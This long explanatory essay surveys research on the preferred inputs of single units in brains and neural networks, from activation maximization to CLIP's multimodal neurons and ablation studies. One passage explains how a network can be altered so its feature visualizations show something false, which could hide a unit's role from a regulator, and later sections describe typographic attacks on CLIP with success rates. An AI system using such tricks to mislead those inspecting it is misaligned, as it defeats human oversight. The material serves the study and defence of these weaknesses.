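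Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a similar approach in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual hierarchy. They made some images to push a recording site beyond its highest natural firing rate, and these predictably raised firing beyond natural levels. They made others to activate one site in a group of 5 to 40 while keeping the rest quiet, which is a stricter test because an image that excites every site would fail it. These images gave them far more independent control over groups of sites than anyone had achieved before, though the control was not perfect.

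### The least exciting images

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked for the images that excite a cell least as well as those that excite it most. They trained networks to predict the responses of cells in macaque V1 and V4, and kept the 443 V1 cells and 205 V4 cells whose responses the networks predicted well. For each cell, they altered one image to maximize the predicted response and another to minimize it. They also ranked 1.2 million natural images by predicted response.

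The study focused on cells that respond to many images to some degree, not just to a few. These cells tend to fire even when the screen is grey, so their firing rate can fall as well as rise. For any one cell, the least exciting images resembled each other about as much as the most exciting images did. In V1, the two sets differed in combinations of orientation, scale and texture. In V4, they differed in contours, colours or textures.

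Karantzas and colleagues then tried to predict each V4 cell's response to an image from the image's similarity to the cell's most exciting images and to its least exciting ones. These two similarities explained an average of 23% of the variation for the broadly responding cells, compared with 4% when the researchers replaced both sets with random images. The least exciting images add information, but about three quarters of the variation remains unexplained. This test also used responses predicted by the network rather than recorded from the cells.

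In recordings from the broadly responding cells, the test image with the lowest predicted response usually reduced a cell's firing below its resting rate. The researchers didn't show the monkeys the images they had generated to suppress firing, and they acknowledge that their conclusions rely heavily on the models. They found similar suppression in models of mouse cells.

The least exciting input can also be informative for artificial units. For the unit with weights (3, 4), it is (−0.6, −0.8), which is just the negative of the most exciting input. But for a unit that computes max(3a, 2.9b), it is about (−0.70, −0.72), because the activation is low only if both a and b are low. The least exciting input therefore shows that the unit depends on b, which the most exciting input does not show.

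### Where brains and networks differ

Finding the gradient takes one backward pass through a network. To estimate it for a living cell, an experimenter could change each of the generator's 4,096 numbers in turn and count spikes. At four images a second, a single step would take about 17 minutes, and noise would hide most of the small differences. Selecting from random variations is slower than following an exact gradient, but it is practical with a living cell.

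Unlike a network unit's activation, a cell's spike count varies between presentations of the same image, so the experimenter has to repeat images. The cell may also respond less as the session goes on. In one of Ponce's experiments, responses to the reference images fell by about 16 spikes per second while responses to the evolved images rose by about 52.

Recording time limits the search even when noise doesn't. In the V4 recordings, monkeys saw 15 images in each 2.1-second trial. At that rate, showing them the 1.2 million images that Karantzas and colleagues gave their models would take about 47 hours without a break. Searching with a model of the cell avoids this limit, but the image it finds may score highly because of the model's errors, so the experimenter still has to test that image on the cell.

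Experimenters also record only a tiny fraction of the cells in a brain area. Erhan and colleagues could feed each unit's best image into the network and measure the other units' activations. Most images excited their own unit much more than the others. Ponce and colleagues could make the same comparison only among the few dozen sites on an electrode array, so an image that looks specific to one cell may excite many cells that nobody recorded.

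## Whether preferred inputs show what a unit does

A preferred input shows what activates a unit most strongly. Nearly all of the unit's responses are weaker, and they may come from other kinds of input.

Suppose a researcher shows a unit a million photographs. The 1,000 that activate it most strongly all show clocks, and their activations average 50. Another 99,000 produce activations averaging 5, and these show plates, faces, fur, road signs and handwriting, with nothing obvious in common. The rest produce no activation. The top images would all show clocks, and an image generated to maximize the unit's activation probably would too. But clocks contribute only 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 to the unit's total activation, while the other photographs contribute 99,000 × 5 = 495,000. About 91% of the activation that the unit passes to later layers therefore comes from photographs of other things.

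A unit's top images can't show whether its weaker responses come from weaker versions of the same thing, such as a clock that is blurred or half hidden, though this may be true of many units.

A generated image can even look unlike any of the real inputs that excite the unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to static but its generated image is plain grey. This could happen if the unit's activation were 200 minus the sum, over 10,000 pixels, of each pixel's squared difference from mid-grey, with negative results set to zero. Static that varies around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a sum of about 100, so the activation is about 100. A photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a sum of about 625, so the activation is zero. In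 a collection of such photographs and static, only the static would excite the unit, but gradient ascent would produce a plain grey image, which gives the maximum activation of 200.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend controlled experiments with people to test whether pictures of a unit's preferred inputs help anyone understand a network. A group in Tübingen ran several such experiments.

### Predicting responses from pictures

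Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict the responses of units in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). In each trial, a participant saw nine images that excite a unit most and nine that excite it least, and had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, activates it strongly. The reference images were ImageNet photographs in some trials and images generated with Olah's method in others.

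Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% of the time with photographs. They also took about 3.7 seconds longer to reach a correct answer with generated images than with photographs. The generated images do contain useful information, since participants did little better than guessing without reference images. Neither experience with neural networks nor choosing units that looked easy to interpret made a significant difference.

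The photographs had an obvious advantage, since participants were judging other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these pictures are meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reply, but they also made the task about as easy as they could. Participants would do very well on the invented clock unit, because anyone who has just seen nine clocks will choose a clock over a photograph that doesn't activate the unit. They could do this without learning anything about the other 91% of the unit's activation.

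Supporters of generated images also claim that they can isolate the feature a unit responds to. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, so they may not show whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face. Optimization should add only what raises the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 online participants and two of the researchers.

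In one experiment, researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering part of the picture. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows which feature matters should choose the copy where that feature is still visible.

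| Task and reference images | Generated | Photographs | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski, first experiment: nine most and nine least exciting | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Borowski, second experiment: nine most and nine least exciting | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Borowski, second experiment: one most exciting | 64% | 73% | not tested |
| Zimmermann, covered photographs: nine most exciting | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

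Someone who always chose the copy that leaves the main object visible would get about 63% of the covered photographs right, so the reference images added little to this simple rule. Generated images did no better than ordinary photographs, and the two researchers scored only slightly higher than the online participants. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried photographs with everything blurred except the patch that most affected the unit. These helped no more than the other images, even though they show almost exactly where the feature is.

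This suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the units or the test itself. Participants tended to do worse when the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and a square of fixed size may not cover the relevant feature well. A better image might still help, but the experiment does not support the claim that generated images are especially good at isolating causes.

### Moderate responses and newer networks

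Larger networks might have more readable units, because a network with more units has less need to use one unit for several features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated Borowski's task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 online participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable weights and were trained on between one million and 400 million images.

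With photographs as references, scores were about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, were harder. Generated images helped less than photographs for every network tested with them. They helped more with a network trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to its input, which fits the explanation that static is the sum of many such changes. The newest of the nine designs dates from 2022, so the finding may not hold for later vision models.

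A small change to the task affected scores much more than any difference between networks did. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the reference images but replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones. The strongly activating photograph now came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still a strong response, since only about 13,000 photographs in a collection of 1.3 million would exceed it. Scores dropped sharply, and when the reference images were generated, they fell almost to the level of guessing. When the reference images were photographs, scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs were not necessarily easy to predict with less extreme ones.

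Some decline is expected, because the two test photographs differ less in how strongly they activate the unit. The researchers also considered whether the references and test photographs might belong to separate groups of responses, which would make the task unfair. They found one smooth distribution of activations with no separate peak at the top. However, images in a smooth distribution can still differ in content. The clock unit's activations, for example, could decline smoothly from clocks to plates to handwriting. If many real units are like this, the low scores accurately measure how little their top images explain.

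### Pictures that mislead by design

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can change a unit's generated image almost without changing how the network treats photographs. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers add a classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during activation maximization. Telling them apart is easy because optimization starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. Three more units then compute

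B = max(0, D − 100E),

C = max(0, F − 100(1 − E)),

A = B + C.

Assume that D and F never exceed 100. For a photograph of a feather with F = 30 and D = 2, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 30 and A is 30. During optimization E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a doughnut, even though A responds only to feathers when the input is a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit like this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant made the generated images show the Mona Lisa. A second method needs no classifier. Generated images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay inactive at any activation a photograph can produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the generated images for all 512 units nearly identical,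 with no change in accuracy.

A company could in principle use such a trick to hide a unit's role from a regulator who relied on generated images. Looking at photographs as well would expose the doughnut circuit, because the photographs that activate A show feathers. But Geirhos and colleagues cite 2024 work by other researchers who found ways to manipulate natural examples too.

For unaltered networks, the same researchers compared activations layer by layer. They generated an image for each of InceptionV1's output units, whose classes they knew, and measured how similarly a layer responds to, say, the generated cat and photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The result was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier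 layers, then, the generated cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane does.

Their conclusion that generated images don't explain how networks process natural ones seems too strong for this test. The comparison covers all of a layer's units, including many that may contribute nothing to the cat score, and a generated cat could still activate the few that do contribute. The result shows that a generated image is a poor substitute for a photograph, even when it activates the right output unit.

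### What the extremes can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also prove how little anyone can infer from a perfect visualization. They treat a unit as a function f that maps an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The user knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and has to predict f for other images.

If the user always guesses the midpoint between the two activations, the error is never more than half the range. By the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that f comes from a trained neural network or is monotonic.

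A unit with a single pixel as its input shows why. Suppose its activation is 0 for black and 1 for white, and never falls as the pixel gets brighter. One such unit might stay at 0 until the pixel is almost white, and another might reach nearly 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly brighter than black. They have the same preferred and least exciting inputs, but at mid-grey one gives 0 and the other nearly 1. A user who sees only those two inputs cannot even tell whether the activation at mid-grey is closer to 0 or 1, and a second theorem extends this result to neural networks in general.

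These results have very few exceptions, among them constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input. If f can change only slowly between similar images, a user who knows the limit on that change can at least tell which extreme f's value is closer to. Even a weighted sum of two or more pixels can't be predicted from its extremes. Both 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are lowest when both pixels are black and highest when both are white, but for the image (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

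That last case depends on limiting each pixel separately. Under Erhan's limit on the norm of the whole image, the best input would reveal the ratio of the weights. More complicated functions would still be unpredictable from the best input under either limit.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that preferred inputs reveal what a unit does, but they don't show that trained units usually behave like the one-pixel pair. If they did, Borowski's participants could hardly have predicted so many responses. The proofs also assume that the user knows only the extremes. A researcher who measures the responses in between has much more evidence about the unit.

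### The curve detectors

The best defence of single-unit descriptions is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which did measure the responses in between. It belongs to a research programme introduced in *Zoom In* (2020), which claims that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between units. *Curve Detectors* takes a modest test case of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which seems to respond to curves at a particular orientation. It studies one of them, unit 379, in the most detail.

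| Evidence | Finding | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images, with a diversity term | All show curves | A second, equally strong preference |
| Photographs from across the unit's range | Strong responses come from clear curves, weak ones from flatter or tilted curves | An unrelated theme that begins just below the top |
| Attribution: activations in the layer before, multiplied by the unit's weights | Curved edges drive the response | A response to clocks as objects, although many top images show clocks |
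| Tuning curves | The response declines smoothly on either side of a preferred orientation | A response to curves at any angle |
| Drawn curves and angles | Plain curves excite the unit very strongly, sharp angles less | Dependence on colour, texture or objects that accompany curves |
| Units with weights set by hand | Similar responses to drawn curves | The need for an unknown mechanism to explain those responses |

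The drawn curves are especially convincing because they contain none of the things that accompany curves in photographs. Some raised the unit's activation 24 standard deviations above its average for the photographs. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and five colleagues tested their understanding in a different way. They used their account of how the network detects curves to set the weights of replacement units by hand, and these units approximated the originals over a range of curve sizes and orientations. Knowing only the original units' preferred inputs would not have been enough to set those weights.

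The evidence is weaker for moderate responses. Unit 379 fires for about 11% of image patches, usually weakly. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The researchers then combined the labels with how often each level of activation occurs, much as in the clock unit calculation. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation, far more than the clock unit's 9%. The other 45% came from images that Cammarata did not classify as curves.

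Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. When they used attribution on images labelled as unrelated, many turned out to contain faint curves, and they suggest that the unit detects curves better than a person does in these cases. Some of the labels were probably wrong, but attribution can't establish how many, because it shows what the previous layer passed on, and that layer's output could also wrongly indicate a curve. A second labeller or a conventional curve-finding program would be a more independent check.

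Barely visible changes to the angle or bend of a drawn curve could also shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations. So although "curve detector" is a good summary of what the unit does, it won't predict the unit's response to every curve.

It is also unclear how far the method extends. Two numbers, orientation and curvature, describe most of what matters about a simple curve, so the researchers could draw curves across the full range of both, but nobody can do the same for dog heads. The researchers expected the work on curve units to take a week, and it took months. GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running even their simple prediction task on all of them would cost about $25,000.

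Cammarata and colleagues answer that they had understood the basics of the curve units at first glance and the longer study mostly added detail. They seem to have been right about those ten units. But unit 406 in the next layer looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

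## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that some units in CLIP's image encoder respond to a thing's written name as well as to its picture. They compared these units to the Halle Berry cell in the human brain, which also responds to both.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the internet, so that an image's list would resemble its own caption's list more than the lists of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description of each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description that matches best.

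This training makes it useful for the image network to recognise written words. A photograph of a shop sign that says "bakery" probably has a caption about a bakery, even if no bread is visible. Photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and posters with his name tend to have similar captions, so training favours similar representations for all three. But training doesn't require a dedicated Spider-Man unit, since a pattern over many units could match the captions just as well.

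### What the units respond to

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, focusing on the mid-sized RN50x4. They mainly used activation maximization and a search for the images that excite each unit most. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which words excited each unit.

A generated image often shows only one of the things a unit responds to, so they developed a way to steer it towards a theme such as faces or text. They first trained a linear classifier to recognise the theme from an earlier layer's activations g. They then maximized

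f(g) + w · (g ⊙ ∇f(g)),

where f(g) is the unit's activation, w holds the classifier's weights, ∇f(g) is the gradient and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose two earlier units both respond to faces, with activation 2 and classifier weight 1, but the gradient is 3 for one and 0 for the other. The first adds 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 to the score and the second adds nothing, so the method favours only those face features that also excite the chosen unit. The researcher still picks the theme, so a generated face doesn't show that the unit prefers faces to text.

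Unit 244 in RN50x4 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". It also responds to actual spiders, so it isn't specific to one character. Goh and colleagues contrast it with a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

They sorted many other units into families:

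- Person units respond to public figures. One fires for paintings of Jesus, crosses and his written name.
- Region units respond to place names, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and often to the right part of an unlabelled world map. By a conservative count, they make up about 4% of the layer.
- Emotion units respond to facial expressions, body language and words. A happiness unit fires for smiles and for "joy".

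Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 units to be interpretable and another 18% to respond to several unrelated things. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 64% to 88%, which accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the researchers read too much into the pictures.

The researchers checked a few units more thoroughly. For one that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", they labelled more than 400 images without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest responses came from flags, country names and other national associations. Medium responses were much more common and depended mostly on the ethnicity of the people pictured. Someone looking only at the top images would have concluded that the unit responds to countries and missed most of what activates it.

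### The Donald Trump unit

Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. To study the Trump unit in RN50x4, they divided its range of activations into equal intervals, took a fixed number of images from each, and sorted about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including images of his political symbols and slogans.

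Such a plot shows how often a strong response is correct, but not how many Trump-related images the unit misses. Suppose one image in 1,000 relates to Trump and the unit's activation stays near zero for a tenth of those. A million images would then contain 100 misses among nearly a million unrelated images. A sample of 50 images with near-zero activations would almost certainly include none of the misses.

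The researchers also searched for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches. Photographs of Trump excited the unit most, while those of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, excited it less. This test used only clear photographs of faces, so it provides little evidence about how reliably the unit responds to caricatures or slogans.

A localist such as Bowers could say that the unit represents only Trump and that its response to Pence is spillover. Goh and colleagues think that the unit helps to represent Pence. The activations fit both views, but a researcher could test them by fixing the unit at zero and checking whether CLIP becomes worse at matching pictures of Pence to his name. The same test can't be done in a patient's brain.

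Some images pushed the unit's weighted sum below zero, including pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The labelled set had only four images about black and gay rights, so the researchers collected twenty more from an image search. Most gave values about three to six standard deviations below zero. These negative values are informative about the unit's weights, but later layers can't use them directly because the unit outputs zero for every negative sum.

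### How close the likeness to human cells is

| | Human cells, 2005 | CLIP units, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 signals from eight patients, 343 of them from single cells | Every unit in the layer |
| Stimuli | About 94 pictures for screening, then about 89 showing 14 people or things | Up to millions of images, with about 650 labelled for the Trump unit |
| Repeats | Six showings of each picture | None needed, since the activation doesn't vary |
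| Test of invariance | ROC area compared with 99 random groups of pictures | Researchers' inspection, plus hand-labelled images for a few units |
| Written names | Eight of 132 responsive cells responded to a person and that person's name | Shown by example |
| Associates | The Jennifer Aniston cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow | The Trump unit fired weakly for Mike Pence |

The CLIP researchers measured the main similarity between CLIP units and the cells in the 2005 study: one unit can respond to photographs, drawings and written words on the same subject. But the 2005 study applied one statistical test to all its cells, while the CLIP researchers chose labels for most of the units by looking at examples.

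The comparison with the brain began as an observation by Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, and "became the overall framing", according to the article's notes. OpenAI's announcement went further and suggested that abstraction may be a mechanism common to artificial and natural vision. The likeness is weak evidence for that, because OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with words. Feucht finds the analogy a little odd for this reason in the course notes she wrote with Bau. The notes also report that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, now doubts that line of work.

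Goh and colleagues are more cautious in the article itself, where they avoid the term "concept neuron" because it might lead people to overinterpret the units. They distinguish the units from grandmother cells because the units also respond to associated things. They compare them to topics in a language model, which group words that tend to occur together. That seems a better description of a unit that fires for Spider-Man, spiders and the villains in his films. They also note that CLIP recognises most people through combinations of units, so the Trump unit is an exception.

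### Whether the units affect CLIP's answers

Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the units in this layer, with a penalty that left an average of three units per class. The correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A unit for birds, for example, counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and storks. The units carry useful information, but the researchers trained this classifier separately from CLIP, so its weights don't show how CLIP uses the units.

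For CLIP's own comparison of images with text, they used the approximation

score = (x · Wt) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖),

where x lists the image units' activations, t is the text network's output and W is a matrix of fixed weights. For any text, Wt gives a weight for each image unit. The weights for "I feel bored" favour a relaxed unit and a grumpy unit, and those for "I feel surprised" favour celebration and shock. The researchers removed some units from these lists by hand, so the real combinations are less tidy. To check them, they fed CLIP a blank image, raised the top unit for each emotion and confirmed that the score for the emotion's name rose. This shows that the unit can affect the answer, though not how much it matters for ordinary photographs.

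An invented example shows how writing can change CLIP's answer. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives an animal unit an activation of 4 and a finance unit an activation of 1. If "dog" has weights (3, 0) on these units and "piggy bank" has weights (1, 2), "dog" scores 12 and "piggy bank" scores 6. If someone writes dollar signs on the photograph and the finance unit rises to 6, "piggy bank" scores 4 + 12 = 16, while "dog" still scores 12. Dividing by the norm of x, the vector of activations, doesn't change which label scores higher, because both scores are divided by the same number.

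CLIP's finance unit, number 1330, responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". Goh and colleagues call misleading CLIP with such text a typographic attack. They tested it by printing the same text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack counted as successful if the linear classifier's top answer became the intended wrong class.

| Text added | Intended wrong class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
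|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks worked 97% of the time. That rate isn't typical of arbitrary words, because the researchers had searched for texts that worked well. An attacker needs only a pen and paper, since handwritten labels on everyday objects could also change the classification.

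"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" found the piggy bank, waste container and Siamese cat attacks by looking for units that responded to particular text, so its descriptions of those units led to correct predictions about the network's mistakes. It found other attacks, including the one for shark, by trying the names of ImageNet classes, which requires no knowledge of any unit. Text also changes many units at once, so a successful attack doesn't show that the finance unit caused the mistake. A stricter test would add the dollar signs while holding that unit at its original activation. If the network still labeled the dog a piggy bank, other units must have been enough to cause the error.

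### Biased associations

Some units link groups of people to hostile or degrading ideas. OpenAI describes a Middle East unit (1895) associated with terrorism, an immigration unit (395) that responds to Latin America, and a unit (1257) that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

A unit that responds to a sensitive topic doesn't prove that the model behaves in a prejudiced way. As Goh and colleagues point out, a unit that detects hate speech could help CLIP match a hateful image to a caption that refutes it. They also compared patterns across many units, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on how one unit is labeled. They rendered words as images, subtracted the average activations for 10,000 English words, and measured the cosine similarity of the remaining patterns, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Among words that did not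 contain "terror", "Muslims" was the most similar to "terrorist", with a similarity of 0.52.

The weights for emotions also showed other associations, such as one between "pressured" and Asian culture. A developer can use these results to decide where to look for harm, but would have to test the model in a particular use to measure it.

### The missing San Francisco unit

CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. OpenAI's researchers noticed this with their own photographs, but they could not find a San Francisco unit. CLIP also did not seem to represent the city as a simple combination of units for things like "California" and "city". The researchers suspected that it uses a direction or some more complicated structure.

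A failed search can't rule out such a unit. But if CLIP has none, even a complete and correct list of its units would leave out its ability to recognise the city.

### Pictures in a language model

Training on pictures with captions is an obvious explanation for CLIP's multimodal units. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a system that combined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an image network trained without text. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, converted BEIT's output into inputs for GPT-J, whose weights stayed fixed.

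When the researchers matched the converted images to the nearest words in GPT-J's vocabulary, the words fitted the pictures no better than words matched to random inputs. But inside GPT-J they found units that respond to particular things in an image and make related words more likely in the caption. One unit responds to horses and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

To find such units, they multiplied each unit's activation by the gradient of the score for a word in the caption. If a unit has activation 4 and the gradient is 0.5, setting the unit to zero should lower the score by about 2. Ablating the 6,400 highest-ranked units reduced the word's probability by 80% on average, while ablating 6,400 random units from the same layers hardly changed it.

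GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 such units each, so 6,400 units are only about 1.4% of the total, but that is still far more than one unit per concept. The researchers also chose the units for their estimated effect on that word, so some drop was likely. More interestingly, pictures can activate units whose links to words formed during training on text alone.

### Effects hidden by other units

Many current versions of CLIP process images with a transformer, which divides each image into patches and uses components called attention heads to collect information from different parts of the image. The heads pass much of this information to a summary called the class token, from which CLIP computes its output.

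Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that ablating a unit in CLIP can be misleading because other units may compensate. For example, suppose unit A adds 5 to the score for "car" and unit B adds 1. If B's contribution rises to 5 when A is ablated, the total falls only from 6 to 5. The experimenter would conclude that A contributes 1, although it normally contributes 5.

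They therefore calculated what each unit contributes to the output through the later attention heads. For each patch, they multiplied the unit's activation by a head's attention to that patch and by fixed weights, then added up the results. When they replaced these contributions with their averages for all the units in one layer at once, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. It fell only to 52.3% when they replaced the activations themselves, because the rest of the network could adjust.

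Each unit had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, so the units are highly selective in what they contribute. But Gandelsman and colleagues found that one unit often contributes to several unrelated concepts, such as yachts and convertible cars. They used these overlaps to generate pictures of one thing that CLIP would misclassify as another. CLIP classified about 23% of their dog pictures as deer, compared with fewer than 1% when they chose the units at random. Like the dollar signs, these pictures exploit what a unit responds to, but they contain objects instead of words.

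### Where the written word enters

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of CLIP that makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks. They printed misleading words on photographs and trained linear classifiers to identify either the object or the word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

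Hufe and colleagues then measured how much of each head's attention went to patches containing text. A few heads, all in the second half of the layers, scored clearly higher than the rest. The highest-scoring head in one model was also unusually active on some ordinary ImageNet photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags.

They switched off such heads by preventing them from writing to the class token, starting with the highest-scoring ones. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on the altered photographs, and they stopped before accuracy on normal ones fell by a full percentage point. They switched off at most about a tenth of the heads, and accuracy on altered ImageNet photographs rose by up to 22 points. The method also helped a model that classifies skin lesions. Misleading text had reduced its accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off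 the heads recovered up to 19 points.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found text-reading heads without using labelled objects. They rewrote each head's output as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. In some heads, most entries responded to similar objects, while in others they responded to pictures with little in common except writing. The table compares the two methods across five CLIP models, using three collections of photographs with misleading text.

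| Percentage of objects recognised | Normal photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to CLIP | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, attribution method | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

Individual results varied around these averages. Another version of Liu and colleagues' method reduced the largest model's accuracy on normal photographs by 2.9 points. Suppressing heads only on images that made those heads unusually active cut the loss to 0.4 points.

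The two groups disagree on where CLIP reads text. Liu and colleagues looked for heads to suppress only in the last fifth of the layers, whereas the highest-scoring head that Hufe and colleagues describe in their smallest model is about halfway through. Since both interventions work, text probably reaches the class token through several heads at different depths.

Both groups studied transformers, so their results don't show how text reaches the finance unit in RN50x4, which is mostly convolutional. The defences also leave text in the image patches. Hufe and colleagues warn that systems such as LLaVA, which pass the patches to a language model, may therefore still be open to attack.

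## What happens when selective units are removed

Switching off a few attention heads made CLIP much better at ignoring misleading labels, which is good evidence that those heads carry information about written words to its output. Some years earlier, researchers had used the same kind of test on single units in smaller networks to find out whether a network depends most on its most selective units. They reached different answers, partly because they measured damage differently.

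### What to remove and what to measure

Experimenters usually ablate a unit by setting its activation to zero, but they can also set it to the unit's average activation. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that setting units to their averages did significantly more harm than setting them to zero. This is the opposite of what one would expect, because the average is the constant closest to the unit's real activations in mean squared distance.

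When clamping a unit to zero does less harm than clamping it to its average, the reason may be that many units are silent most of the time. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest, so its average is 1. Clamping it to zero changes nothing on 90% of the images, whereas clamping it to 1 changes its activation on every image, to a value it never takes by itself. Doing this to a hundred units sends later layers weak signals for a hundred things at once. But for a unit that averages 10 and always stays between 9 and 11, zero is far outside the normal range and the average is never off by more than 1, so the better choice depends on the network. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, studied networks without convolutional layers and found a few cases in which the average did slightly less harm.

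The experimenter also has to choose between measuring accuracy and loss. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If an ablation lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6 on a photograph of a cat, "cat" is still the network's top answer, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Loss therefore reflects small effects that don't change accuracy. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and it can be calculated separately for each class, which turned out to be important.

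### Selectivity and damage in three networks

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a small one for MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They computed each unit's class selectivity index, then removed that unit alone and recorded the effect on the loss on test images. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between selectivity and the damage caused by removal, which is 1 if both rank the units in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed.

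On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095. Selectivity rank therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in damage rank, and many highly selective units had little effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

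Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing a unit, although it seemed somewhat related to damage in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. However, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) report in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that one of the best predictors of a unit's importance is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which does not measure what the unit responds to.

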